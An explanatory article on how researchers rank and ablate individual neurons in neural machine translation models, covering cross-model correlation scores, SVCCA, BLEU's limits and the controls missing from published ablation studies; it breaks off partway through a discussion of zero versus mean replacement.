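# Finding and Ablating the Neurons That Matter in Neural Machine Translation

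## Translation models, their neurons, and what it means for a neuron to matter

Neural machine translation uses a neural network to translate text. The network's behaviour depends on millions of numerical parameters, which its developers fit to large collections of existing translations instead of writing in grammar rules or a dictionary. To translate a sentence, the network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, and researchers call each slot that holds one of these numbers a neuron. Since about 2016, researchers have ranked neurons by importance, switched off the top-ranked ones or set them to chosen values, and checked the effect on the translations.

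Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, trace the interest in analyzing neural networks to how they differ from older language systems. Those systems often relied on features that people had defined, such as parts of speech, so an engineer could, at least in theory, look up how much weight the system gave to each. A network that learns everything from pairs of sentences has no such list of features. Very small networks can be described completely, as Rumelhart and McClelland did in 1986 for a simplified model of the English past tense with 8 input units and 8 output units. A translation model is far too big for that, so researchers need a way to choose which neurons to look at.

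### One sentence through an encoder-decoder

Suppose a model has to turn "The committee published its report" into Spanish, where a good translation is "El comité publicó su informe". The model first looks up each English word in a table that holds one vector per word, that is, one list of numbers, say 500 of them. (Most practical systems cut words into smaller pieces before this step, which changes little in what follows.)

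The encoder then turns the five vectors into five new ones. The table entry for "published" is the same in every sentence, but the encoder's vector for it also depends on the other words around it. Together, the five new vectors must contain the information needed to produce the Spanish verb: its meaning, its past tense, and the fact that its subject is singular.

The decoder writes the Spanish sentence one word at a time. Before each word, a mechanism called attention compares the decoder's current state with each of the five encoder vectors, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes the weighted average of the vectors to the decoder. When the decoder is about to write "publicó", most of the weight would normally be on the vector for "published". The decoder uses this average and its own state to compute a probability for every word in the Spanish vocabulary. The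 model picks a likely word, feeds it back in, and repeats until it produces an end marker. Belinkov and Glass reproduce a figure showing such weights from the paper that introduced attention. The model in the figure translates "European Economic Area" into French, and the largest weights fall on the English words in reverse order because French puts the noun first.

### What counts as a neuron

*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) defines a neuron as the output of a single dimension of any component of a network. If the encoder's vector for "published" has 500 entries, the layer that produced it has 500 neurons, and the activation of neuron 37 for "published" is the vector's 37th entry. The same neuron has a different value for "committee", and quite possibly for "published" in another sentence.

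The definition covers things that work quite differently. In the translation models of the mid-2010s the encoder was usually an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network, which means that it goes through the sentence word by word and carries a state forward from each word to the next. Each LSTM neuron has its own memory cell $c$. At word $t$ the network updates the cell and computes the activation $h$ from it:

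$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is new content, and $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old memory stays, how much new content enters, and how much of the updated memory appears in the activation. The network computes all four from the current word and the previous activations of every neuron in the layer. The activation always lies between −1 and 1. Because the cell persists, a neuron can hold a value over a long stretch of text. Sajjad and colleagues cite Karpathy and colleagues (2015), who found recurrent neurons that activate inside quotation marks and brackets. The figure of 500 neurons is realistic, since Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) studied two-layer LSTM models of that width in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*.

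The Transformer, which appeared in 2017, has no memory cells and does not need to go through the source word by word. Each of its layers has an attention part, which moves information between word positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. In the standard version of the original model the feed-forward part expands a vector of 512 numbers to 2,048 hidden units and then shrinks it back to 512. For a Transformer, "neuron" will mean one of these hidden units unless a study uses the word otherwise. If $x$ is the vector coming in, neuron $j$ has the activation

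$$a_j = \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

and the layer adds $\sum_j a_j v_j$ (plus a constant) to the vector that passes through. So each neuron has a pattern $w_j$ that it responds to and a fixed change $v_j$ that it makes, scaled by how strongly it responds.

This is why results about LSTM neurons don't automatically transfer to Transformers. Zero is the middle of an LSTM neuron's range. If such a neuron sits near +0.8 for one kind of word and −0.8 for another, setting it to zero gives it a value halfway between the two, which it may rarely take by itself. For the Transformer neuron above, zero is the inactive state, so setting it to zero removes only its own contribution $a_j v_j$ at that point. Many newer Transformers replace the $\max$ with functions whose values can drop below zero, which makes "inactive" harder to define. The neurons also occupy different positions in the model. The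 decoder's attention reads the top layer of an LSTM encoder, so it can't bypass damage there, whereas a feed-forward neuron adds to a vector that would have passed through the layer anyway. Sajjad and colleagues also report a comparison by Wu and colleagues (2020), who found that different architectures may have similar representations overall while their individual neurons behave differently.

### BLEU, the usual yardstick

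To find out whether a neuron matters for translation, somebody has to measure translation quality before and after tampering with it. Most of the studies from the LSTM years use BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a machine translation and a human reference. It counts how many of the machine's single words, two-word runs, three-word runs and four-word runs also occur in the reference. If $p_n$ is the matching share for runs of length $n$, then

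$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times B \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $B$ is a penalty that drops below 1 when the translation is shorter than the reference. Take the reference "the committee published its report on Monday morning" and three machine translations of the same length, so that $B = 1$:

| Machine translation | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the committee published its findings on Monday morning | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 50 |
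| the committee published its budget on Monday morning | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 50 |
| the committee publishes its report on Monday morning | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 59 |

"Findings" is a good choice and "budget" is a mistake, yet the two get the same score. The translation with the wrong tense scores higher than both, only because the altered word is nearer to the start of the sentence and breaks fewer four-word runs. In practice researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, which evens out such accidents, but the score still doesn't measure meaning. If switching off some neurons makes BLEU collapse, something important has broken, but the score can't be used to tell what. BLEU may also hardly move when switching off a neuron damages only the tense of verbs, even though every reader would notice.

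The field has largely stopped using BLEU to rank systems. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the main yearly competition, and in 2025 its automatic measures for most language pairs were language models acting as judges and metrics trained on human ratings (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). But one system that came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair did considerably worse with human annotators. Cohere's model report, *North Small Translate* (2026), drops xCOMET and MetricX, two of the best-known trained metrics, on the ground that they no longer track human judgement well.

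### Carried, used, understood

Saying that a neuron "matters" for tense can mean that it carries information about tense, so that someone who saw only its activations could tell past from present better than by guessing. It can also mean that the model uses this information, so that changing the activations would change the translation. Or it can mean that a person can describe what the neuron does, and the description holds for new sentences. Neurons meet some of these criteria but not others more often than one might expect.

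Belinkov and Glass give an example of a model that carries information without fully using it. Vanmassenhove and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to predict tense from the vectors that a translation model's encoder produced for whole sentences. The classifier was correct about 90% of the time, but the model's translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time. Vanmassenhove and colleagues concluded that some of the information is lost during decoding. This is reasonable, though the two percentages measure different things and the model clearly uses much of the information. Belinkov and Glass also cite Cífka and Bojar (2018), who compared several translation models and found that those with better BLEU scores tended to have representations that did worse on classification tasks. So how well a classifier can predict a property from a model's representations is a poor guide to how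 much that property contributes to the translation.

The gap between a neuron's importance and our understanding of it is harder to measure. A neuron may be vital to the output but respond to nothing we can name, or it may be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. Labels can also be too narrow when they are based on a limited set of sentences. Sajjad and colleagues describe a neuron that seemed to respond to horse racing when researchers sorted existing sentences by its activation. Poerner and colleagues (2018) then generated new text designed to activate it and found that it responded to racing in general.

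Researchers have three main tools for these questions:

- Probing means training a small classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the activations of a model whose own parameters stay fixed. If the classifier succeeds on words it has not seen, the activations carry the information.
- Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation with a fixed value, usually zero, while the model runs. If the translations get worse, the model was relying on that neuron.
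- Attribution means estimating how much each neuron contributes to an output without ablating it, usually from gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if the activation shifted slightly. It is much cheaper than ablating every neuron in turn, but the result is an estimate.

None of these describes a neuron in words, so people still have to look at the sentences on which it is active and judge what it responds to, as they did with the racing neuron.

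Ablation comes closest to showing that a model uses a neuron, but finding no effect is weak evidence that it doesn't. If two neurons hold the same information, removing either may do nothing because the other still supplies it. Testing pairs would catch this, but 500 neurons make 124,750 pairs, which would take a lot of translation runs. Triples and larger groups quickly become too numerous to test, and Sajjad and colleagues note that finding the best group exactly means trying every combination. Every practical method therefore takes a shortcut, so it may miss some groups.

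### Localized or distributed

The question behind all this work is whether a network's knowledge of language is localized, with each piece carried by a few neurons, or distributed, with each piece spread over many.

The encoder's vector for "published" might represent tense with a single neuron that is strongly positive for past-tense verbs and strongly negative for present-tense ones. Or a hundred neurons might each shift very slightly with tense, so that only a weighted sum of them, called a direction when treated as one unit, separates past from present reliably. A probe that reads the entire vector could do equally well in both cases. Shi and colleagues (2016), whose study Belinkov and Glass use as their worked example, trained such probes on the encoders of English–French and English–German models and found a good deal of syntax there, at the level of both words and whole sentences.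 Determining how many neurons encode that syntax requires examining them individually, which these probes did not do.

The answer may differ between properties and between models. In one comparison that Sajjad and colleagues report, fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector, needed two neurons to capture any given morphological or syntactic property. BERT, a Transformer language model whose vectors depend on context, needed up to 35 for the same performance. Training choices matter too. Many developers train with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step and so discourages the network from depending on any one of them. A neuron may therefore look dispensable because of dropout. Li and colleagues (2016) found neurons specialized in word frequency in a set of word vectors trained without dropout, whereas with dropout the information was spread more redundantly.

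This question is partly a matter of curiosity about how these models work, but the answer also has practical uses. If the gender of a translated word or the tense of a sentence depended on a handful of neurons, an engineer could change either one by setting those neurons while the model runs, for example to correct a biased translation, without retraining. If it depended on thousands of neurons that also serve other functions, the same edit would disrupt those functions too. The answer also matters for pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller or faster. Sajjad and colleagues describe experiments by Dalvi and colleagues (2020) in which a separate classifier took language models' activations as input. For several tasks, fewer than 10% of the neurons were enough to keep more than 97% of the performance. Writing a whole sentence in another language may well require more neurons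 than these classification tasks did.

### What translates now

Translation systems have changed architecture twice during this research. LSTM models with attention date from 2014, and researchers were still studying them in 2018, by which time Transformers, at first also with an encoder and a decoder, were replacing them. General language models came next. The WMT organisers subtitled their 2023 findings "LLMs are here but not quite there yet" (an LLM is a large language model). Two years later, Kocmi and colleagues called such models the predominant approach, though six outside teams still mentioned an encoder-decoder. Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. For the 2026 competition, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had language models write a pool of candidate translations for each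 passage and then vote on the candidates in pairs, in all 23 translation directions. Working systems have therefore moved on from LSTMs, but the LSTM results remain some of the most detailed neuron studies that exist. The language models in use today are mostly Transformers with no separate encoder. A single stack of layers takes in the source text and writes the translation. Many still have feed-forward neurons much like those described above, but researchers can no longer switch neurons off at a point between encoder and decoder.

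## Ranking neurons by agreement between separately trained models

A probe can find only the properties that a researcher has thought to label. To find a tense neuron with a classifier, for example, the researcher must already suspect that tense is worth looking for and have thousands of verbs marked for it. Bau and colleagues avoid the need for labels by ranking neurons by how closely they match neurons in other, separately trained models. Training starts from random parameter values, so there is no reason for two models to develop matching neurons unless the task or the data pushes both the same way. If a neuron has a close match in another model, they guess that it carries something translation needs.

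Bau and colleagues trained their models on the United Nations parallel corpus, a large collection of UN documents in several languages. The models translate English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, or, as auto-encoders, reproduce the English input. For each of these six targets, they trained three models on different parts of the corpus, 500,000 sentences each, which makes 18 models. All are LSTMs with attention, two layers deep and 500 neurons wide. A small convolutional network builds each word's input vector from its characters. They chose this over splitting words into pieces so that they could match each activation to a whole word. They rank only the 500 neurons of the encoder's top layer.

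All 18 models take English input, so the same sentences can go through every encoder. Each neuron produces one number per word, and these numbers can be compared word by word across models. But neuron 37 in one model doesn't correspond to neuron 37 in another, because reordering a layer's neurons together with their connections leaves the model's output unchanged. Every comparison therefore has to start with a search for the neuron's counterpart in the other model.

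### One neuron against one neuron

The basic tool is the Pearson correlation. For two columns $x$ and $y$ over $T$ words, with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, it is

$$\rho(x,y) = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(x_t-\bar{x})(y_t-\bar{y})}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}$$

The numerator is positive when the two neurons tend to be above their averages on the same words, and negative when one tends to be above its average where the other is below. The standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ measure how far each column's values spread around their average. Dividing by them keeps the result between −1 and 1 and makes it independent of scale. A neuron with the values 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4 on three words and one with 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 have a correlation of exactly 1, although the second varies half as much.

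Bau and colleagues ignore the sign of the correlation. This makes sense for LSTM neurons, because an LSTM would work just as well with the sign of a neuron's activation flipped if the connections around it flipped too. One model may therefore use positive values for the present tense where another uses negative ones.

Write $x_i^m$ for neuron $i$ of model $m$. The first two scores are

$$\text{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{m' \neq m}\,\max_{j}\,|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})|$$

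$$\text{MinCorr}(x_i^m) = \min_{m' \neq m}\,\max_{j}\,|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})|$$

Both begin by finding the neuron's best match in each of the other models. MaxCorr keeps the highest of these values and MinCorr the lowest. Take three models, and two neurons A and B in the first:

| Neuron | Best match in model 2 | Best match in model 3 | MaxCorr | MinCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
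| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

MaxCorr ranks neuron A first because A has a very close match in one model, even though it has only a weak match in the other. MinCorr ranks neuron B first because B has a fairly good match in both.

The choice of models matters more than this small example suggests. Adding a model to the pool can only raise a neuron's MaxCorr or leave it unchanged, and the reverse is true of MinCorr. With 17 other models, the two scores can differ widely. One tense neuron in an English–Arabic model has a correlation of −0.69 with its strongest counterpart, which is in an English–French model, but its best correlation in one of the auto-encoders is only 0.03 in absolute value. Its MaxCorr is therefore 0.69 and its MinCorr 0.03. Bau and colleagues suggest that an auto-encoder needs little information about tense because it only copies. They make a similar point about Chinese,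 which has no explicit tense marking and for which the best matches were 0.51, 0.30 and 0.18. If that is right, a low MinCorr may mean only that another model in the pool had an easier task. MinCorr ranks highest the neurons that have close counterparts in every other model, including the models that don't translate.

### Matches spread over many neurons

Both scores miss information that is in a single neuron in one model but spread across several in another. Suppose a neuron in the first model equals the sum of $k$ independent neurons with equal variance in the second. Its correlation with each of them is then $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.71 for two neurons, 0.50 for four and 0.10 for a hundred. MaxCorr would rank the neuron lower as $k$ grows, even though the second model contains all of its information.

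LinReg, the third score, catches this case. It uses linear regression to predict the neuron from all 500 neurons of another model:

$$\hat{x}_i^m = b + \sum_{j=1}^{500} w_j\, x_j^{m'}$$

The regression finds the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ that minimize the average squared difference between $\hat{x}_i^m$ and the real activation. Bau and colleagues rank neurons by this remaining error, smallest first. In the example above, the error is zero for any $k$.

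The fourth method, SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), allows for information that is spread across neurons in both models. It starts with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sum of a layer's neurons that varies most from word to word, with a limit on the overall size of the weights. PCA then finds the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The early sums, or components, usually account for most of the variance. Bau and colleagues keep enough components to cover 99% of the variance in each model and drop the rest, which vary very little.

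The second step, canonical correlation analysis, takes the reduced layers $x'$ and $y'$ of two models and looks for one weighted sum in each, such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{u,\,v}\ \rho(u \cdot x',\; v \cdot y')$$

It then looks for the best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it runs out of dimensions. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) describes how to find all the pairs at once. After the components are scaled to the same length, a singular value decomposition of their products gives every pair and its correlation. SVCCA ranks directions, so it doesn't identify individual neurons to examine, and switching off one direction slightly changes the values of many neurons.

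The four methods differ in where they allow the shared information to sit:

| Score | In the ranked model | In the other models |
|---|---|---|
| MaxCorr | one neuron | one neuron, in at least one model |
| MinCorr | one neuron | one neuron, in every model |
| LinReg | one neuron | a weighted sum of neurons |
| SVCCA | a weighted sum of neurons | a weighted sum of neurons |

The rankings overlap a good deal near the top. Bau and colleagues list the top 20 neurons by each score for one English–Spanish model, and seven neurons appear on all three lists. MinCorr and LinReg share 12 neurons, and MaxCorr and LinReg share eight. Two random lists of 20 out of 500 neurons would share fewer than one on average.

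### A possible bias in LinReg

Correlation doesn't depend on how much a neuron moves, but squared error does. If the regression explains a share $R^2$ of a neuron's variance $\sigma^2$, the remaining error is

$$\text{error} = \sigma^2\,(1 - R^2)$$

Suppose one neuron has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other model explains 90% of its variance. Its error is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. A second neuron has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other model explains none of its variance, so its error is 0.01. The second neuron ranks higher because its activation varies so little that predicting the mean gives a small error.

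The usual remedy is to divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation first. The error then becomes $1 - R^2$, which removes the problem. Bau and colleagues describe a ranking by mean squared error and do not mention this step. If they skipped it, LinReg to some extent favours neurons whose activations vary little.

Scale probably doesn't explain most of the top of LinReg's ranking. In the printed lists, 13 of its first 20 neurons also appear in the top 20 of MaxCorr or MinCorr, neither of which depends on scale. The other seven may rank highly because of scale. Wu and colleagues, a team that included several of the same researchers, later used a version of the regression score that divides the size of the prediction by the size of the neuron's activations. The vision study that inspired the approach also scaled its units before any regression.

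### The same idea with three models

The same six researchers published a simpler variant at almost the same time in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018). They split the training data for one language pair into three equal parts, trained a model on each, and scored every neuron by its best correlation with any neuron in the other two models. They did this for English to French and French to English with 2 million UN sentences, and for German to English with data from a translation competition. They also applied the method to language models trained on the source side of the same data. Their translation encoders read each sentence in both directions, and the ranking covers about 2,000 neurons instead of 500.

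This method compares only models trained for the same task, so auto-encoders and Chinese models can't affect the scores. The formula is the same as MaxCorr's, except that Dalvi and colleagues print it without the absolute value. If their code follows the printed formula, a neuron whose only close counterpart is negatively correlated with it gets a low score for no good reason.

Dalvi and colleagues also tested whether one model would be enough. They ranked the neurons of a single German–English model by variance, and separately by distance from the mean. Fewer than 10% of the top 50 neurons overlapped with the cross-model ranking, and switching off neurons in either single-model order harmed translations less than using the cross-model order. This makes it unlikely that ranking by agreement between models is just an indirect way of picking the neurons that vary most.

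### Do neurons recur?

All of this rests on the assumption that separately trained models do develop similar neurons. The idea comes from computer vision. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting points. The four were almost equally accurate, at between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues then looked for each unit's best match in another network by correlation. Some units had near-perfect twins, but the share with no match above 0.5 was large and varied a lot with depth:

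| Convolutional layer | Units with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

When a unit has no twin in the other network, that network may still hold the same information, spread over several units. In an example from Li and colleagues, one network might represent human faces with six units and another with five, which leaves one of the six without a partner. They tested this with a regression that predicts a unit of one network from units of the other and penalizes the use of many units. It needed 4.7 units on average in the first layer and 2.5 in the second, so much of what looked unique in those two layers was shared among a few units. In the deeper layers the regression worked badly even without the penalty, for reasons they did not fully understand.

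For translation models, the most detailed evidence comes from the tense neuron in the English–Arabic model. Bau and colleagues took its closest counterpart in each of the other models and measured how well that counterpart alone predicts tense. It was the best tense predictor among the 500 neurons in 7 of the 14 other translation models, and in the top ten in 13. In the remaining one, an English–Russian model, it ranked 27th and was nearly useless for predicting tense. This is good evidence that the counterparts do the same job and aren't just statistically similar, but it covers only one neuron, which Bau and colleagues chose because it already predicted tense well.

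Agreement gets weaker when the models differ in design. In the comparison mentioned earlier, Wu and colleagues applied scores related to these to ELMo, BERT, GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet, language models from 2018 and 2019 that include both LSTMs and Transformers. Between different models, matching single neurons gave low values, while predicting single neurons from a whole layer of another model gave the highest. Wu and colleagues saw no major difference when they averaged only the best-matching neurons, which suggests that the layer averages weren't hiding a few strong pairs. They couldn't fully separate the effects of design and data, because the different families of models were trained on different texts. Still, Bau and colleagues proposed their scores for models with different architectures too, and for such a group these results favour LinReg over MaxCorr.

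Two more recent studies kept the design fixed and varied only the training run. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models with different random seeds, over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Between 1% and 5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in another model, and these "universal" neurons usually had a clear interpretation.

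Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison at three points during training, with five GPT-2 Small models and 5 million tokens. Both studies examined Transformers that predict the next word, and GPT-2 is far smaller than the language models that translate today. But the second study corrects for a weakness in MaxCorr. When a neuron has thousands of candidate partners, the best of them may correlate fairly well even if the models have no matching neurons. Nandan and colleagues therefore also correlate each neuron with random mixtures of the other model's neurons, and subtract the best of these correlations from the best correlation with a real neuron. They call a neuron universal if the difference is above 0.5. By this standard, 4.7% of neurons were universal after 100,000 training steps and 5.7% after 300,000. These percentages depend heavily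 on the cut-off. At 300,000 steps, 11.3% of neurons are universal with a cut-off of 0.4, and 2.4% with 0.6.

Bau and colleagues' scores have no such baseline, even though a neuron in their models can have 8,500 candidate partners (17 models with 500 neurons each). The lack of a baseline probably affects some neurons more than others, which makes it a bigger problem. If much of a layer's activity rises and falls with some simple property, a neuron that follows this property will correlate with almost any mixture of the layer's neurons. It then gets a high MaxCorr whether or not any single neuron in the other model specializes in that property. Many of the neurons that MaxCorr and MinCorr rank highest follow a very simple property, the word's position in the sentence.

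If only about one neuron in twenty has a real counterpart in separately trained models, the lower part of an agreement ranking means little, because it sorts neurons by small differences between poor matches. The share may well be higher in LSTM translation models, which have far fewer neurons, so we can't assume the GPT-2 figure applies to them. Still, the figure suggests that the top of these rankings is more reliable than the rest.

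### Common, easy to learn, or needed

A neuron may recur across separately trained models because translation depends on it, or because any model trained on this text would learn it early and easily. The ranking alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Ablation is the natural test of the assumption, and its results favour it. Switching off the neurons with the highest agreement scores lowers the LSTM translation models' BLEU far more than switching off those with the lowest. Nandan and colleagues report the same pattern in GPT-2. Zeroing all universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, with the largest effect in the first layer, whereas zeroing all the others changed them very little. The second finding is hard to take at face value, because the others make up about 94% of the feed-forward neurons and a language model should perform very badly without them.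 The result needs to be repeated independently before anyone relies on it, though it would take a large error to reverse the order of the two groups.

Another result from Bau and colleagues casts some doubt on the assumption, although they present it as a convenience. They also computed MaxCorr from a single training run by comparing the finished model with checkpoints, which are copies saved earlier in the run. For an English–Spanish model, 8 of the top 10 neurons and 34 of the top 50 were the same as in the ranking from separate models. For an English–Arabic model, the numbers were 7 and 33. Two random sets of 50 neurons out of 500 would share about five. Someone with only one model can therefore get a similar ranking from checkpoints, which are a by-product of training. But a neuron that correlates strongly with its earlier version had already stopped changing. If such neurons are largely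 the same as those that recur across models, then agreement may partly measure how soon a neuron settles, and a model can settle early on features that are easy to learn but not important.

Word frequency may also bias an agreement ranking. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far the predictions of language models differ when only the random seed changes. The models came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent words and function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rare words and content words. The study compared outputs, not neurons, but if neurons behave likewise, the ranking will favour those that respond to grammar and punctuation, which occur in every sentence.

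The arithmetic of correlation adds to the tilt. Imagine a neuron that jumps by 1 whenever a certain word appears and otherwise wobbles around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Another model has a neuron that jumps on exactly the same word, with a wobble of its own. If the word makes up a share $p$ of the text, the correlation between the two neurons is

$$\rho = \frac{p(1-p)}{p(1-p) + 0.01}$$

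This gives 0.83 for something as common as a comma, perhaps one word in 20, and 0.01 for a word that appears once in 10,000 words. The two models agree perfectly on both, but MaxCorr would rank the rare word's neuron near the bottom. Some models may also have no neuron for the rare word. Li and colleagues found units in every convolutional layer without a close match in the other network, and concluded that these features are rare and not always learned.

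A high agreement score is some evidence that a neuron matters, but a low one is very weak evidence that it doesn't. A neuron that keeps one rare but crucial word from being mistranslated would look unimportant by this ranking. It would probably also look unimportant under ablation if the measure is BLEU, which a few wrong words barely change.

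## What translation loses when neurons are set to zero

Agreement between separately trained models is only indirect evidence that translation depends on a neuron. Bau and colleagues tested their rankings more directly by setting neurons to zero in a trained model and measuring how far BLEU fell. Dalvi and colleagues did the same with their three-model ranking. In both studies, zeroing the top-ranked neurons reduced BLEU far more than zeroing the bottom-ranked ones. How much this proves depends on what the drop is compared with and how zeroing neurons affects the decoder.

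### Between the encoder and the decoder

Bau and colleagues intervene after the encoder has finished and before the decoder starts:

1. Run the encoder on a source sentence as usual. This gives one vector of 500 numbers per word.
2. In every one of these vectors, set the entries of the chosen neurons to zero.
3. Run the decoder on the altered vectors to get a translation.
4. Do this for the whole test set and compute BLEU.
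5. Zero more neurons and start again, once working down from the top of the ranking and once working up from the bottom.

The encoder produces five vectors for "The committee published its report". If neurons 37 and 212 rank highest, step 2 sets entries 37 and 212 of each vector to zero and leaves the other 498 entries unchanged.

The timing matters because an LSTM feeds its activations back into the computation for the next word. Zeroing neuron 37 while the encoder was still reading would have distorted the other neurons too, from the second word on. Bau and colleagues zero it after the encoder has finished, which limits the damage to what the decoder receives. But the decoder uses the vectors twice, first to compute the attention weights and then to take the weighted average. Zeroing a neuron can therefore shift attention to the wrong source word as well as remove information from the right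 one, and both errors lower BLEU.

SVCCA ranks weighted sums of neurons, so it offers no single entry to set to zero. Bau and colleagues remove these directions by projection. Let $E$ be a table with one row per word and one column per neuron, and let $C$ be a matrix with one SVCCA direction in each column. They delete the first or last $k$ columns of $C$ and compute

$$E' = E\,C\,(C^{T}C)^{-1}C^{T}$$

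Each row of $E'$ is the combination of the remaining directions that is closest to the original row. For example, if a layer has two neurons with activations 0.6 and 0.2 for some word, and the only remaining direction is $(1, 1)$, the projection replaces them with $(0.4, 0.4)$, the closest multiple of $(1, 1)$. This changes both activations without setting either to zero, keeping their average and erasing their difference.

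### The size of the damage

| Model | What was removed | BLEU points lost |
|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | top 50 of 500 neurons (10%) | 15–20 |
| English–Spanish | bottom 50 of 500 neurons (10%) | 2–3 |
| English–Spanish | top 5 SVCCA directions (1%) | about 15 |
| English–French, French–English, German–English | top 50 of about 2,000 neurons (2.5%) | 15–20 |
| English–French, French–English, German–English | bottom 50 of about 2,000 neurons (2.5%) | about 0.5 |

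The English–Spanish rows come from Bau and colleagues, who found similar curves for MaxCorr, MinCorr and LinReg. They also found in three language pairs that zeroing the top neurons in the MaxCorr ranking hurt translation more than zeroing the bottom ones. The other two rows come from Dalvi and colleagues, who also repeated the experiment on language models. Measured by perplexity (how badly a model predicts the next word), the top neurons again mattered more.

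Removing five SVCCA directions damages translation about as much as zeroing fifty neurons, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because removing one direction can slightly alter hundreds of neurons. Still, the comparison suggests that some of the most important information in the encoder is spread across many neurons. If it were concentrated in a few, zeroing them would do as much damage as removing the directions.

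The gap between losing 2–3 points and losing 0.5 points when the bottom neurons are zeroed is probably weak evidence of a difference between the two rankings. Fifty neurons are a tenth of the layer in one study and a fortieth of the ranked neurons in the other. The bottom 50 in the larger model are therefore a more extreme selection, and zeroing them leaves more neurons intact.

### No random sets

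Neither study reports ablating random sets of neurons, so the difference between the top and bottom of a ranking doesn't show whether the top neurons are unusually important. If zeroing 50 random neurons in the English–Spanish model lowered the translation score by 14 points, the top 50 would be only slightly more important than average, and the ranking would mainly have identified some nearly idle neurons at the bottom. If it lowered the score by 4 points, the top 50 would be exceptional.

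The control adds little work by the standards of these experiments, since it only takes more translation runs. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) compared the damage from each of its groups of neurons with the damage from 1,000 random groups of the same size. If fewer than ten of the random groups do as much damage as the chosen group, chance is a poor explanation for that group's effect.

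The single-model rankings that Dalvi and colleagues tried, by variance and by distance from the mean, partly make up for the lack of a comparison with random neurons. Zeroing neurons in these orders did less damage than following the cross-model order, whether they started from the high end or the low end. A random set would presumably fall between the high-variance and low-variance neurons, so it is unlikely to do more harm than either. The high-variance results are also some evidence against the idea that the top cross-model neurons matter only because their activations are large and zeroing them changes the vector a lot. Zeroing high-variance neurons should also change the vector a lot, but it did less damage.

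In an English–French model, Dalvi and colleagues zeroed neurons in two more orders, taken from classifiers trained to predict part of speech and semantic categories. Zeroing the neurons most useful to these classifiers hurt translation less than zeroing the top neurons in the cross-model ranking, but more than zeroing the bottom ones. The semantic order did slightly more damage than the part-of-speech order. So the neurons that best predict a word's part of speech are not the ones this model depends on most, at least as measured by BLEU.

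This evidence supports the claim that neurons at the top of the agreement ranking matter more than most others, but it doesn't establish how much more. It also doesn't show whether any single one of them matters, because the published losses are for groups of 50 neurons.

### Zero is also a value

Setting a neuron to zero may not show how the decoder would translate without it. The decoder still multiplies that neuron's entry by its learned weights, and a value of zero may itself carry information.

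One of the position neurons that Dalvi and colleagues found is strongly negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle, and strongly positive at the end. Setting it to zero everywhere makes every word appear to the decoder to come from the middle of the sentence, which is false for most words. Position neurons are common near the top of these rankings, so some of the 15 to 20 points may be lost because information about position is misleading rather than missing.

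For other neurons, zero may be a value that almost never occurs. *Circuit Breaking* (2023), a study of how to remove unwanted behaviour from language models, warns that an unusual zero can itself act as a strong signal. Training with dropout would set some neurons to zero, but a different set at every step rather than the same 50 for every word.

A little arithmetic shows which neurons zeroing affects unfairly. If a neuron has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, replacing its activation $x$ with a constant $c$ changes it by an average squared amount of

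$$\mathbb{E}\,(x-c)^2 = \sigma^2 + (\mu - c)^2$$

This is smallest when $c$ is the mean. Replacing $x$ with a value that the neuron took on some other, randomly chosen input gives $2\sigma^2$. Here are two invented neurons:

| Neuron | Zero | Mean | Value from another input |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean 0, standard deviation 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| mean 0.6, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

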